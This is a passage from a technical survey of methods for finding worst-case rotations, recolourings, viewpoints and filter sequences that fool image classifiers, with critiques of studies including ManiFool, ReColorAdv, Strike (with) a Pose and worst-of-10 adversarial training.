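Here f_p is the displacement of pixel p, N(p) is the set of pixels next to it, and L_adv falls as the network's output moves towards a wrong label the attacker has chosen. The second term penalizes neighbouring pixels that move differently, which keeps the distortion smooth. The solver is L-BFGS, a gradient method that also estimates curvature from earlier steps.

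The attack succeeded on 99.56% and 98.84% of pictures for two CIFAR-10 networks, and on at least 99.95% for three MNIST networks. These rates are high, particularly because each success had to produce the chosen label rather than any wrong label.

However, the rates don't describe a fixed perturbation set. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) points out that the method doesn't directly limit the size of the distortion, so the solver can keep distorting an image until the label changes. The missing limit doesn't explain the attack's success, though, because Laidlaw and Feizi later bounded how far each pixel could move, and the attack still reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 0.9%.

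A more important objection for rotations is that this attack finds failures close to the original picture, so its success rate is no evidence that gradients could find a bad angle. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that the attack tends to rearrange pixels locally in a few regions, whatever the value of τ, rather than turn or reshape the whole object. The penalty makes this unsurprising. In a 30° rotation, the movements of neighbouring pixels differ by about half a pixel. Summing these differences over a 32×32 picture and multiplying by the τ of 0.05 that Xiao and colleagues used gives a penalty of about 100, which is likely to be far more than the solver could gain by changing the network's scores.

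### Colour functions and renderers

Laidlaw and Feizi's main attack, ReColorAdv, changes colours instead of positions. A single function maps every colour in the picture to a new one, so two pixels that start out the same colour also end up the same colour. The attack stores the function's values on a lattice of 16 × 32 × 32 colours, interpolates between them, and adjusts them by gradient descent. A penalty keeps similar colours changing in similar ways, and no colour coordinate may change by more than 6% of its range.

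Gradient ascent reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 4.4% after 100 steps and 3.0% after 300. The number of steps mattered more for a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training against pixel noise. Its accuracy under the attack was 64.8% after 100 steps and 59.2% after 300, so stopping at 100 steps overstated its robustness by at least 5.6 points.

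The same approach extends to three-dimensional scenes if the renderer, the program that turns a scene into a picture, is differentiable, because the chain rule can then be applied to the renderer instead of the blending formula. Laidlaw and Feizi mention a 2019 attack by Zeng and co-authors that changes the lighting, surface colours, materials and position of objects in a rendered scene. Lighting and colour usually change a picture gradually, which suits gradient ascent. Moving an object is harder because a pixel at its edge can switch abruptly from the object to the background, and a large movement, like a rotation, passes through many different pictures. Success with lighting is therefore weak evidence that gradients can find the worst camera pose.

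### ManiFool and its distance from the optimum

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, made gradients work on rotations, shifts and scaling by asking for something easier. Their algorithm, ManiFool, looks for the smallest transformation that changes the network's answer, not for the highest loss within fixed limits. It works as follows:

1. Choose a rival label and compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the correct label's lead over it.
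2. Find the combination of small rotations, shifts and so on that comes closest to moving the pixels against that gradient.
3. Choose the step length that reduces the lead most, add part of the previous step as momentum, and transform the picture.
4. Repeat until the answer changes, then do the same for other likely labels and keep the smallest transformation.

Step 2 also solves the problem of units. If J is the matrix of pixel changes per unit of each parameter, and ∇f is the gradient of the lead, the direction is

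$$-(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}\nabla f$$

Changing from degrees to radians scales J by the same factor wherever it appears, and the factors cancel, so the image moves in the same way.

Engstrom and colleagues objected that, with so many local peaks in the loss, nobody knew how close ManiFool came to the true optimum. Kanbak and colleagues had measured this in one setting. On 1,000 MNIST digits and a small network, they compared ManiFool with Manitest, an earlier method that searches a grid and is certain to find the smallest damaging transformation on it. Distance here measures how much the picture changes along the way, so a lower figure means a better search:

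| Transformations | ManiFool | Manitest | ManiFool's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts (2 parameters) | 1.68 in 2.6 s | 1.54 in 2.7 s | 9% |
| Scaling and shifts (3) | 1.41 in 6.2 s | 1.32 in 34.6 s | 7% |
| Rotation and shifts (3) | 1.40 in 3.6 s | 1.33 in 23.9 s | 5% |
| Rotation, scaling and shifts (4) | 1.26 in 3.1 s | 1.25 in 29.5 s | 1% |

ManiFool came fairly close on average and was up to ten times as fast. But an average excess of 5% could come from a few pictures on which the search did very badly. The objection also still stands for larger pictures. Kanbak and colleagues used only ManiFool to compare ImageNet networks, and concluded that within one family, deeper networks tolerate larger transformations. If ManiFool searches less well on deeper networks, those networks would look more robust than they are.

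ManiFool's easier goal probably explains much of its good result. It starts from the unchanged picture and only has to find the nearest failure, so it seldom has to cross a dip in the loss, whereas a search for the worst case within 30° may have to cross several.

### Do more parameters make ascent easier?

The attacks on displacements and colours have thousands of parameters, while the attack on rotations and shifts has three. This fits the idea that extra parameters give a search more ways to escape a poor local maximum. So does the fall in ManiFool's excess over Manitest's grid search, from 9% with two parameters to 1% with four. But the grid may also be coarser with four parameters, which would make Manitest a weaker standard.

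A variant of ReColorAdv is a better test. In the standard version with red, green and blue coordinates, the function has 25 × 25 × 25 lattice points with three values each, or 46,875 parameters. Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a separate function for each colour channel, which has only 75 parameters with the same 25 points per channel. Accuracy under this attack was 9.3%, compared with 8.2% under the full version. With the perceptual colour coordinates of the main experiments, the gap was larger, with accuracy of 8.4% under separate functions and 4.4% under the full version. But the full version also allows more kinds of recolouring, so it should lower accuracy more even if both searches were perfect.

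Removing more than 99% of the parameters therefore hardly harmed the search. But 75 parameters is many more than three, and the number may matter below some point. On the runway system, though, adding a second parameter did not help, and the gradient attack fell behind random search.

Extra parameters can also make a search slower. When Laidlaw and Feizi cut the number of steps from 300 to 100, their combined attacks lost the most strength. They suggest this is because these attacks have more parameters to adjust.

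How far a transform moves an image seems to explain the results of gradient ascent at least as well as the number of parameters does. ReColorAdv keeps every colour close to its original value, and stAdv mostly moves pixels locally, so the gradient at the start remains useful for much of the search. A 30° rotation, by contrast, replaces most of the pixels. One test of the two explanations would restrict pixel noise to three fixed patterns, keep the usual small limit on each pixel, and compare ascent with a fine grid search over the amounts of the three patterns. If ascent still found nearly the highest loss, the small distance would be the reason.

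### Composite attacks

An image can be rotated, recoloured and brightened, and the order of these changes may affect the result. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* combines gradient steps for each transformation with a search over their order. The full attack combines changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with pixel noise. It adjusts each component within its own limits, taking ten gradient-sign steps to raise the loss.

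Six components have 720 possible orders, with no slope between them. The attack creates one by replacing the order with a table of weights Z, in which z_ij is the weight of component j in place i. Every row and every column adds up to one. In each place, the attack applies all the components separately and averages the results:

$$x^{(i)}=\sum_j z_{ij}\,A_j\big(x^{(i-1)};\delta_j\big)$$

The loss on the final average is differentiable in the weights. After each gradient step, the attack rescales the table's rows and columns until each adds up to one again. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching items to places, to turn the table into a definite order.

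No order of the transforms could produce the averaged images. If rotation has a weight of one half in the first position, the average shows a faint upright dog on top of a faint tilted one. The gradient may therefore point towards an order that does little damage in practice. This can weaken the search but can't create false failures, because the attack then applies the chosen order to the actual image.

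On ResNet50 networks, choosing the order this way lowered accuracy further than using random orders:

| Network and attack | Random order | Chosen order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training, without pixel noise | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against pixel noise, all six components | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, standard training, without pixel noise | 31.2% | 20.6% |
| ImageNet, trained against pixel noise, all six components | 7.1% | 2.8% |

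Order clearly matters, and in ten repeated runs of the full attack on CIFAR-10 the difference was statistically significant for every network. It is less clear that the gradient on Z causes the difference, because a search that updates the order may try several orders per picture, and the best of several random orders would also beat a single one. Without pixel noise there are only 120 orders, so a tester could try them all on a sample of pictures and see how often the chosen order is the worst.

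### Sampling first, then climbing

Sampling and ascent have complementary weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (2025) tested a hybrid that alternates between gradient-based attack steps on a neural network and a gradient-free local search. The task was to recover a target image, using 100 dissimilar input pictures. At first the hybrid progressed more slowly than the local search alone, because the attack steps did badly near the starting point. They became useful once the local search had moved away from that point, and about half of them succeeded over the whole run. The result supports combining the two methods, but the task involved no rotations, so it doesn't show how well a hybrid would find a worst angle.

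For the dog picture, the simplest hybrid draws ten random angles and runs gradient ascent from the one with the highest loss. It reaches the peak of 3.1 at least 84% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one draw lands within 5° of −23°, where the loss is higher than anywhere on the low peak. A single ascent from a random start reaches it only 20% of the time.

Gradient ascent adds almost nothing if the tester only wants to know whether the model ever fails, because ten random draws find a failure 83% of the time. It helps more when the failing region is the narrow tip of a wide peak. Suppose the model violates a safety requirement only within half a degree of −23°. Ten draws would find the violation about 16% of the time, while the hybrid would find it at least 84% of the time if its steps are small enough not to skip the tip.

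## Tests of Bayesian, evolutionary and other query-based search

Query-based search needs only the model's output at each setting it tries, so unlike gradient ascent, it also works with renderers, simulators and image filters that don't provide gradients. The methods differ in how they use those outputs to choose the next setting.

### Bayesian optimization with one angle

Random sampling ignores its earlier results. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to them, usually a Gaussian process, which treats the losses at different angles as normally distributed and more strongly correlated the closer the angles are. For each untried angle, the model gives a predicted loss μ and a standard deviation σ. If the losses have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before any query, these are

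$$\mu(\varphi)=k(\varphi)^{\top}K^{-1}\ell,\qquad \sigma^2(\varphi)=1-k(\varphi)^{\top}K^{-1}k(\varphi)$$

Here ℓ lists the losses seen so far, K holds the correlations between the queried angles, and k(φ) holds the correlations between those angles and φ. An acquisition function combines μ and σ into a score. A common choice is the upper confidence bound, μ + κσ, where a larger κ gives more weight to uncertainty. The search queries the angle with the highest score, adds the resulting loss to ℓ, and refits the model.

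Take the dog picture, with its peaks of 3.1 at −23° and 0.6 at 8°. Let the correlation between two angles d degrees apart be exp(−d²/200), and let κ = 1. Queries at −20°, 0° and 20° return 1.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives these scores:

| Angle | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −26° | 1.34 | 0.54 | 1.88 |
| −10° | 0.96 | 0.59 | 1.55 |
| 10° | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 30° | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

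The whole degree with the highest score is −26°. The query there returns 1.6, the same as at −20°, so the refitted model predicts a slight hump between the two. The highest score is now at −23°, where the fifth query finds the peak. DIRECT, which has no statistical model of the loss, needed 13 queries to reach 3.08.

The example is lucky because the peak is symmetrical and one of the starting queries landed on its side. Suppose instead that the peak extends only 2° either way, and that queries at −30° and −20° have both returned 0.1. The model then predicts a loss of about 0.11 at −23°, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a loss of 3.1 there looks practically impossible. Software usually estimates the correlation length from the queries, but queries that all miss the peak provide no information about it.

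### Evolution strategies and slopes from queries

An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution over the parameters and moves it towards damaging settings. The best-known version is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which repeats three steps:

1. Draw a population of settings from a normal distribution and query each one.
2. Rank the settings by loss.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the highest-ranked settings, and stretch it in the directions where they lie.

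Suppose the distribution for the dog is centred on −15°, and the draws −22°, −18°, −13° and −9° give losses of 2.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Weighting the two draws with the highest losses by two thirds and one third moves the centre to −20.7°. With several parameters, stretching the distribution captures combinations, so if the worst settings pair a clockwise turn with a shift to the right, later draws tend to do so too.

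*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that CMA-ES needs only the order of the loss values, not the values or their slopes. In the runway system, a jump in position error from 300 to 5,000 metres would therefore affect the search the same way as a rise from 300 to 310, provided the ranking stayed the same. A flat region is still a problem, because equal losses give no ranking.

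Natural evolution strategies use the loss values to estimate a slope. They maximize the average loss under the distribution, and for a normal distribution with centre m and standard deviation s, the slope of that average is

$$\nabla_m\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(m+sz)\big]=\frac1s\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(m+sz)\,z\big]$$

where z is a standard normal draw. A few dozen queries give a rough estimate. The more direct method of finite differences moves each parameter slightly up and down and compares the losses, at a cost of two queries per parameter for every step.

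The two estimates can disagree. At −12° the dog's loss is flat, so a small finite difference gives zero and the search doesn't move. If draws are centred on −12° with a standard deviation of 8°, about a quarter land on the high peak and a tenth on the low one, so the estimated slope points towards −23°. But averaging over such a wide range almost erases a very narrow peak.

### Finding a pose that produces a chosen label

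Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, compared random search with searches guided by two kinds of gradient. They placed three-dimensional models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, in front of a virtual camera and varied six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. For the median object, the Inception-v3 classifier recognized only 3.09% of random poses, so finding a mistake took hardly any search.

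The researchers therefore set a harder task, which was to find a pose that the classifier gives one particular wrong label. Each search began with 300 random poses and then took 100 steps:

| Search | Trials that produced the label (median) | Highest probability of the label (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients through a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

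The searches took the same number of steps but used different numbers of queries. Random search rendered one picture per step. The finite-difference search adjusted nine numbers, because it described each angle by its sine and cosine, so it needed 18 renders to estimate each gradient. Including the starting poses, it used about 2,100 renders, compared with 400 for random search.

If random draws succeed in 78% of trials with 400 renders, they should succeed in more than 99% with 2,100. The test therefore doesn't show that finite differences produce the target label more often for the same number of queries, although they may still be better at raising its probability. The choice of target labels also favoured random search, because they were the 50 wrong labels it had produced most often for each object.

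Alcorn and colleagues warn that the result for renderer gradients is not directly comparable, because they had to adjust the differentiable renderer's lighting by hand and divide the objects' surfaces into smaller triangles. They also found its gradients noisy. The ordinary renderer was several orders of magnitude faster, so it probably produced 18 pictures in less time than the differentiable renderer took to produce one.

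The 97% failure rate on random poses is not a useful measure of robustness either. The allowed poses include buses that are upside down or very close to the camera, and the researchers describe classifying objects in arbitrary poses as ill-posed. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) measured how unstable nine large vision models are across viewpoints and gives another example, a painting seen from an angle that hides its structure. A good search for the worst viewpoint will find such views quickly, so the tester has to exclude them from Δ first.

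Starting from poses that the classifier recognized, the researchers changed one parameter at a time and recorded the smallest of 100 random changes that caused a mistake. For the typical object, that change was about 8° of pitch, 9° of roll or 10° of yaw.

### Bayesian optimization against reinforcement learning

Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, varied nine rendering parameters that set the lighting and the camera's position and angle. They chose the object that the classifier recognized most confidently in each of 55 categories and ran two searches on each.

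One was Bayesian optimization with an upper confidence bound. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a small network chooses one of 100 values for each parameter in turn and gradually makes the choices that led to a high loss more likely. This network starts afresh for every object, unlike policies trained across inputs. The table shows the average probability of the correct label, so lower figures mean a more damaging search:

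| Classifier and search | Start | 100 iterations | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Bayesian | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| AlexNet, reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| ResNet34, Bayesian | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| ResNet34, reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that Bayesian optimization finds weaknesses sooner, but that reinforcement learning eventually finds more severe ones. However, the reinforcement learner used a batch size of 32. If it rendered a full batch at every iteration, its 500 iterations took 16,000 renders, compared with about 500 for Bayesian optimization.

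The table also doesn't record the worst setting found. For AlexNet, the figure for reinforcement learning rises from 64.0% to 65.9%, but the lowest value found so far can't rise. The published algorithm reports the loss at the final step, so a Bayesian search that ends while exploring an uncertain region scores poorly even if it found a much worse setting earlier. A tester would keep the worst setting, and the ranking might change on that measure.

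Nine parameters are also a lot for a Gaussian process. If each query is informative for about a third of each parameter's range, covering one parameter takes three queries, but covering all nine together takes 3⁹ = 19,683. Bayesian optimization may still do well if only a few of the parameters matter. The study doesn't include a random search with the same number of renders, so it doesn't show whether either method beats one.

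In another test, the researchers planted a known weakness by training a network only on views within 30° of horizontal. The reinforcement learner then found failures both from above and from below. This confirms that the search works, but the task was easy, because a random draw from the allowed range of elevation would land in the missing views two times out of three.

### Sequences of image filters

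A Gaussian process needs a measure of distance between settings, and it's not obvious how far "sharpen, then brighten" is from "brighten, then add red". Genetic search doesn't need such a measure. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, built sequences from up to 211 options, each a colour or contrast filter at a particular strength. That gives about 9.4 million possible sequences of three options and 418 billion of five.

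Their genetic algorithm keeps ten filter sequences. It picks pairs of parents, favouring the sequences that lower accuracy most, then cuts each pair at a random point and swaps the ends. Each filter then has a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one. Swapping helps when part of a sequence lowers accuracy by itself, because that part can be kept while the rest changes.

The search looks for one sequence to apply to every picture, which is a weaker attack than choosing a separate sequence for each. It also makes the search easier. A single picture is either right or wrong, but accuracy over 1,000 pictures changes gradually and so gives the algorithm something to rank. Each evaluation below runs the model on a set of pictures: 1,000 for MNIST and for the face detector, the whole test set for CIFAR-10, and 30 for the street scenes. Where the genetic search ran several times, the count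 includes every run:

| Task | Unchanged | Random search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 filters | 99.3% | 16.0%, 10,000 evaluations | 12.2%, 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 filters | 94.6% | 72.4%, 1,000 | 56.5%, 3,030 |
| Street scenes (CamVid), 5 filters | 86.2% | 45.8%, 500 | 31.1%, 1,530 |
| Face detector, 3 filters | 87.8% | 78.9%, 15,000 | 70.5%, 6,060 |
| Face detector, 5 filters | 87.8% | 51.6%, 15,000 | 17.4%, 6,060 |

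Genetic search found lower accuracy than sampling in every test. On CIFAR-10 and the street scenes it also used about three times as many evaluations, so those results are weak evidence that it searches better. The MNIST and face-detector results are better evidence, because there genetic search used only 60% and 40% as many evaluations as sampling. Its advantage on the face detector grew from 8 points with three filters to 34 with five, which fits the idea that sampling becomes less effective as the number of possible settings grows.

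The genetic search's results vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 13 to 15 points for the face detector with five filters and for CIFAR-10. Running the search several times and keeping the worst result is therefore part of the method, and its total compute should include every run.

Volpi and Murino also used both searches in training, with 100 evaluations per random search and 110 per genetic search. They periodically searched for the most damaging sequence and added it to a list from which training drew its filters. Under the genetic test on MNIST, accuracy was 97.9% after training with random search, 97.7% with genetic search and 92.7% with random sequences and no search. On CIFAR-10, it was 86.7% with random search, 91.3% with genetic search and 86.2% with no search, but these figures come from only three networks per method, and the 86.7% has a standard deviation of 5 points. Genetic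 search was clearly better than random search at finding failures, but its advantage in training was small or uncertain.

### Cameras and lights

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used CMA-ES to search over the settings of virtual scenes, with ten parameters for the camera and eleven for each light. They trained seven networks on about half a million pictures with random camera and light settings. Each search started from a correctly classified picture, looked for a nearby misclassified one within the training ranges, and stopped after 15 rounds. Camera changes fooled a ResNet18 in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% of the parameters' range. Lighting changes fooled it in 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. Camera changes fooled the three transformer networks in 85% or 86% of cases.

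The small size of the changes is the important part of this result. The ResNet18 was right on only 75% of random pictures, so ten random settings from the full range would include a mistake about 94% of the time if every object failed at the average rate. The study doesn't report how often random draws near the starting picture cause a mistake. With the usual population for ten parameters, 15 rounds would take about 150 renders, so the natural comparison would have been a random search with 150 draws from the same neighbourhood.

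Madan and colleagues write that gradient descent through a differentiable renderer struggled on these scenes, which they attribute to the small number of parameters. They cite earlier work on synthetic data in which PGD found failures only with more than 60 dimensions. Their own search succeeded on similar data with 20 dimensions. This supports their explanation, although they give no success rates for the gradient search on the rendered scenes.

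They also repeated the search ten times on one unusually robust network trained on the 20-dimensional data. The search succeeded on 14% of points on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so a single run could easily have given a much lower or higher rate.

ViewFool searches for bad viewpoints of real objects. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes how it first builds a neural radiance field, a network that renders an object from any angle, out of photographs from several sides. It then looks for a whole distribution p of damaging viewpoints, with an objective of the form

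$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\delta)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

where L(δ) is the loss on the view from δ and H is the entropy, which is larger for a more spread-out distribution. Without the entropy term, p could shrink to a single viewpoint, and a failure there might be due to a small flaw in the reconstructed object.

A distribution with one centre can still settle around a single peak. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, therefore used a Gaussian mixture, which has several centres and can cover several peaks. For the dog, one centre could settle near −23° and another near 8°, so training would address both. They report significantly better viewpoint robustness for several classifiers. But they used the same attack to build their test collection, ImageNet-V+, so testing on it can't reveal viewpoints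 the attack always misses. They also developed a certification method, which provides a separate check.

Moving a camera can also change a robot's action, even when the robot and the objects around it are in the same state. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) shows this for models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Its method trains on pairs of views and penalizes differences between the resulting actions. The evaluation uses camera placements absent from training, so it measures how well the models generalize but not how they perform at the worst placement.

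*Viewpoint-Agnostic Manipulation Policies with Strategic Vantage Selection* (2025) uses a Gaussian process and an upper confidence bound to search for camera placements where the robot succeeds often, and fine-tunes the policy on them. In simulation, this improved success by an average of 6% for the simplest type of policy and 46% for diffusion policies. Reversing the sign of the objective would make the method search for the worst placement. The reported gains can't show how well that would work, because regions of high success may be broad and smooth while the worst failures are confined to narrow regions.

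### Evolution strategies as the inner solver

*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* tested whether an evolution strategy could replace worst-of-10 in adversarial training on MNIST. Its simplest version draws one new setting at a time near the worst one found so far. If the new setting is worse, the search moves there and multiplies its radius by 1.5. Otherwise, it divides the radius by the fourth root of 1.5, so the radius stays steady when one draw in five finds a worse setting. The method stores the worst setting found for each picture and resumes the search from there on each later pass through the data.

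With rotation and two shifts, the results were as follows. The grid has the 775 settings that Engstrom and colleagues used:

| Inner solver in training | Accuracy under worst-of-10 | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| Worst-of-10 | 96.8% | 87.2% |
| Evolution strategy, 10 queries | 96.0% | 86.2% |
| Evolution strategy, 20 queries | 96.8% | 87.1% |
| Evolution strategy, 50 queries | 96.8% | 90.1% |

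With ten queries each, worst-of-10 did slightly better, even though it doesn't use earlier results to choose later queries. Increasing the search to fifty queries added 3 points of grid accuracy but took about five times as long. The study has no worst-of-50 network, so it can't show whether plain sampling would have gained as much. A tester using only worst-of-10 would also have missed the difference, because all of these networks score about 96% or 97% on that test.

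The evolution strategy did even worse as an attack on a trained model. After 100 queries it left the standard network with 37.9% accuracy, while worst-of-10 left it with 27.2% and the grid with 0%. In testing, the strategy processes each picture only once, so it has no earlier results for that picture to build on. Its samples also cluster around the starting point, although the worst settings often lie near the limits.

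Adding shear and two scale factors brought the number of parameters to six. Worst-of-10 training then gave 75.9% accuracy under worst-of-10 and 39.6% under worst-of-100. Two of the three networks trained with the evolution strategy came close, at 71.4% and 33.2%. The third did far worse, at about 19% and 6%.

CMA-ES failed as an inner solver. Two versions gave an accuracy of 9.80% even on unchanged digits, which is exactly the share of zeros in the MNIST test set, so the networks probably classified every image as zero. The study attributes the failure to the covariance matrix C, which describes the shape of the sampling distribution and did not stabilize. Each search updated C only twice, from populations of six, while the standard formula gives a population size of nine for six parameters.

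A simpler cause may also be an error in how these versions rescale C. They do this after every update to keep its determinant at 1, which stops the distribution from shrinking. The published formula divides C by its determinant, but with six parameters it should divide by the sixth root of the determinant. If the software followed the formula, a determinant of 0.5 would become 32, and then about 0.00000003 after a second rescaling. Versions without this step did better on unchanged digits, at 32% and 34%, but still scored below 1% under worst-of-10. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against CMA-ES with enough evaluations, though it is good evidence against using just two updates per picture.

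### Equal queries and equal time

None of these comparisons controls for running time. Alcorn and colleagues matched steps, Shu and colleagues matched iterations, and Volpi and Murino used unequal numbers of evaluations. The comparison of worst-of-10 with ten queries of an evolution strategy comes closest to a fair test, because queries take up most of the computation in both methods.

Running time matters most for Bayesian optimization, because choosing each query takes computation. Fitting the statistical model exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of queries, and the basic method must wait for each result before it chooses the next setting. Suppose that fitting the model and choosing a setting takes 0.2 seconds on average, and that a graphics processor classifies 1,000 transformed pictures per second in batches. Fifty Bayesian queries then take about 10 seconds. Random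 search makes 10,000 queries in that time, which gives it a 95% chance of finding a failing region that covers 0.03% of Δ. With three image parameters and a fast classifier, Bayesian optimization would need an exceptionally good statistical model to compete with random search.

If each query is a one-minute driving or flight simulation, the extra 0.2 seconds hardly matters. Fifty queries take about 50 minutes with either method, and 50 random draws have a 95% chance of finding a failure only if failures cover at least 5.8% of Δ. A statistical model is then worth fitting, provided there are few parameters and the loss changes gradually enough for one result to help predict the loss at nearby points. Running many simulations at once reduces the model's advantage, because random draws don't depend on earlier results.

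Sudden jumps in the error weaken the case for Bayesian search, even when queries take a lot of time or compute. In the runway system, for example, a smooth Gaussian process would spread each jump over nearby settings, and might predict high errors where there are none or miss a narrow strip where the detector fails. A tester can instead fit the Gaussian process to a quantity that changes more gradually, such as the detector's confidence, and still check every query for an actual failure. CMA-ES is less affected by the size of a jump, but it needs enough queries for several full populations.

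## Training experiments with worst-of-k sampling and their cost

Trying ten random rotations and shifts per picture is a weak test of a finished network, but training on the worst of the ten works surprisingly well. It protects against rotations and shifts much better than training on a single random draw, and doubling the number of draws has added little.

### The training loop

Engstrom and colleagues trained with worst-of-10 as follows:

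1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. For each picture, draw ten random combinations of angle and shifts from Δ.
3. Run the current network on all ten versions and record the loss on each.
4. Keep the version with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the versions kept.
6. Go on to the next batch, with new draws whenever a picture comes up again.

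A forward pass runs the network on a picture, and a backward pass calculates how the loss depends on the weights. Standard training needs one of each per picture, while worst-of-10 training needs ten forward passes and one backward pass. If both kinds of pass take equally long, worst-of-10 training takes 5.5 times as long as standard training (11 passes instead of 2). Engstrom and colleagues give a figure of roughly six times. Under the same assumption, training on the worst of k draws takes (k + 1)/2 times as long, so training on the worst of all 775 grid settings would take 388 times as long.

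Measured training times can be lower than the number of forward and backward passes suggests. *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2021) applied worst-of-k to common kinds of data augmentation, such as blanking out a random square of the picture. With four draws, going through the CIFAR-10 training set once took 58 seconds, compared with 36 for standard training. That is 1.6 times as long, while counting passes gives an estimate of 2.5. The extra forward passes are probably faster because the software doesn't have to store the intermediate results that a backward pass needs. If each further draw added the same amount of time, worst-of-10 would take between 2.5 and 3 times as long as standard training.

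Gong and colleagues saved more time by choosing the worst version of each picture at a reduced size, then training on that version at full size. This cut the time from 58 seconds to 47, and accuracy on unchanged pictures stayed within 0.3 points. They did not measure worst-case accuracy for this shortcut, and failures that depend on fine detail may not show up in a small picture.

### Ten draws against one

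Engstrom and colleagues compared worst-of-10 with training on one random rotation and shift per picture. The grid has the usual 775 settings:

| Data and training | Unchanged | One random setting | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one draw | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10, one draw | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
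| ImageNet, one draw | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

On CIFAR-10, the two methods differ by only 1.4 points when tested with one random setting, but by 10.3 points when tested on the grid. On ImageNet, training on one random draw hardly helped, since the standard network already had a grid accuracy of 31.42%.

Part of the 20-point gain on ImageNet reflects better accuracy overall, because the network trained on single draws also lost 10 points on unchanged pictures. The improvement is still large after allowing for this difference. Of the unchanged pictures that each network classified correctly, about 50% were still classified correctly at every grid point after training on single draws, compared with 69% after worst-of-10 training.

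Widening the range of the sampled perturbations takes no extra time. When Engstrom and colleagues trained with rotations of up to 40° and proportionally larger shifts, but tested on the original range, worst-of-10 training reached 71.15% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet grid accuracy fell to 50.23%.

After worst-of-10 training, voting at test time over several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each picture raised the best grid accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Voting isn't reliable without robust training, as it lowered the standard MNIST network's grid accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%.

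### A penalty for inconsistent answers

Yang and colleagues obtained similar results with another network on CIFAR-10. Averaged over five runs, grid accuracy was 58.29% after training on one random draw and 71.17% after worst-of-10. (Their comparison with a finer grid gives 70.35% for worst-of-10, probably because they trained the methods without a penalty at two batch sizes and reported the better result here.)

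They then added a consistency penalty, which grows when the network gives different answers for a picture and its transformed version. One form of the training objective is

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\max_{\delta}\sum_j p_j(\delta)\,\log\frac{p_j(\delta)}{p_j(0)}$$

Here p_j(δ) is the probability that the network assigns to label j after the transformation, p_j(0) is the probability for the unchanged picture, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a network with two labels gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the upright picture and 0.5 at −23°, the sum is 0.51. It would be zero if the probability were 0.9 at both angles. The inner solver searches for the transformation with the largest divergence instead of the one with the highest loss.

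Another version penalizes the squared difference between the network's raw scores, and takes the ordinary loss on the worst transformed picture. Both versions benefited much more from the first ten draws than from the next ten:

| Draws per picture | Grid accuracy, penalty on probabilities | Grid accuracy, penalty on raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.40% | 71.49% |
| 10 | 77.34% | 75.90% |
| 20 | 77.52% | 76.78% |

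(One table in the study lists 73.22% for a single draw with the penalty on raw scores, but two others give that figure for the penalty on probabilities, so the 71.49% listed elsewhere is probably correct.)

One random draw with the penalty on probabilities beat ten draws without a penalty, by 73.40% to 71.17%. It also needs less computation, with four passes (one forward and one backward on both the unchanged and the transformed picture) compared with 11 for plain worst-of-10. On SVHN the two methods were about equal, at 90.69% and 90.35%.

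Going from 10 to 20 draws added 0.18 points when the penalty was on probabilities, which is within the variation between runs. It added 0.88 points when the penalty was on raw scores, which is probably a real gain. Yang and colleagues write that 20 draws took about three times more training time. They must mean more than a single draw took, since doubling the draws can't triple the time.

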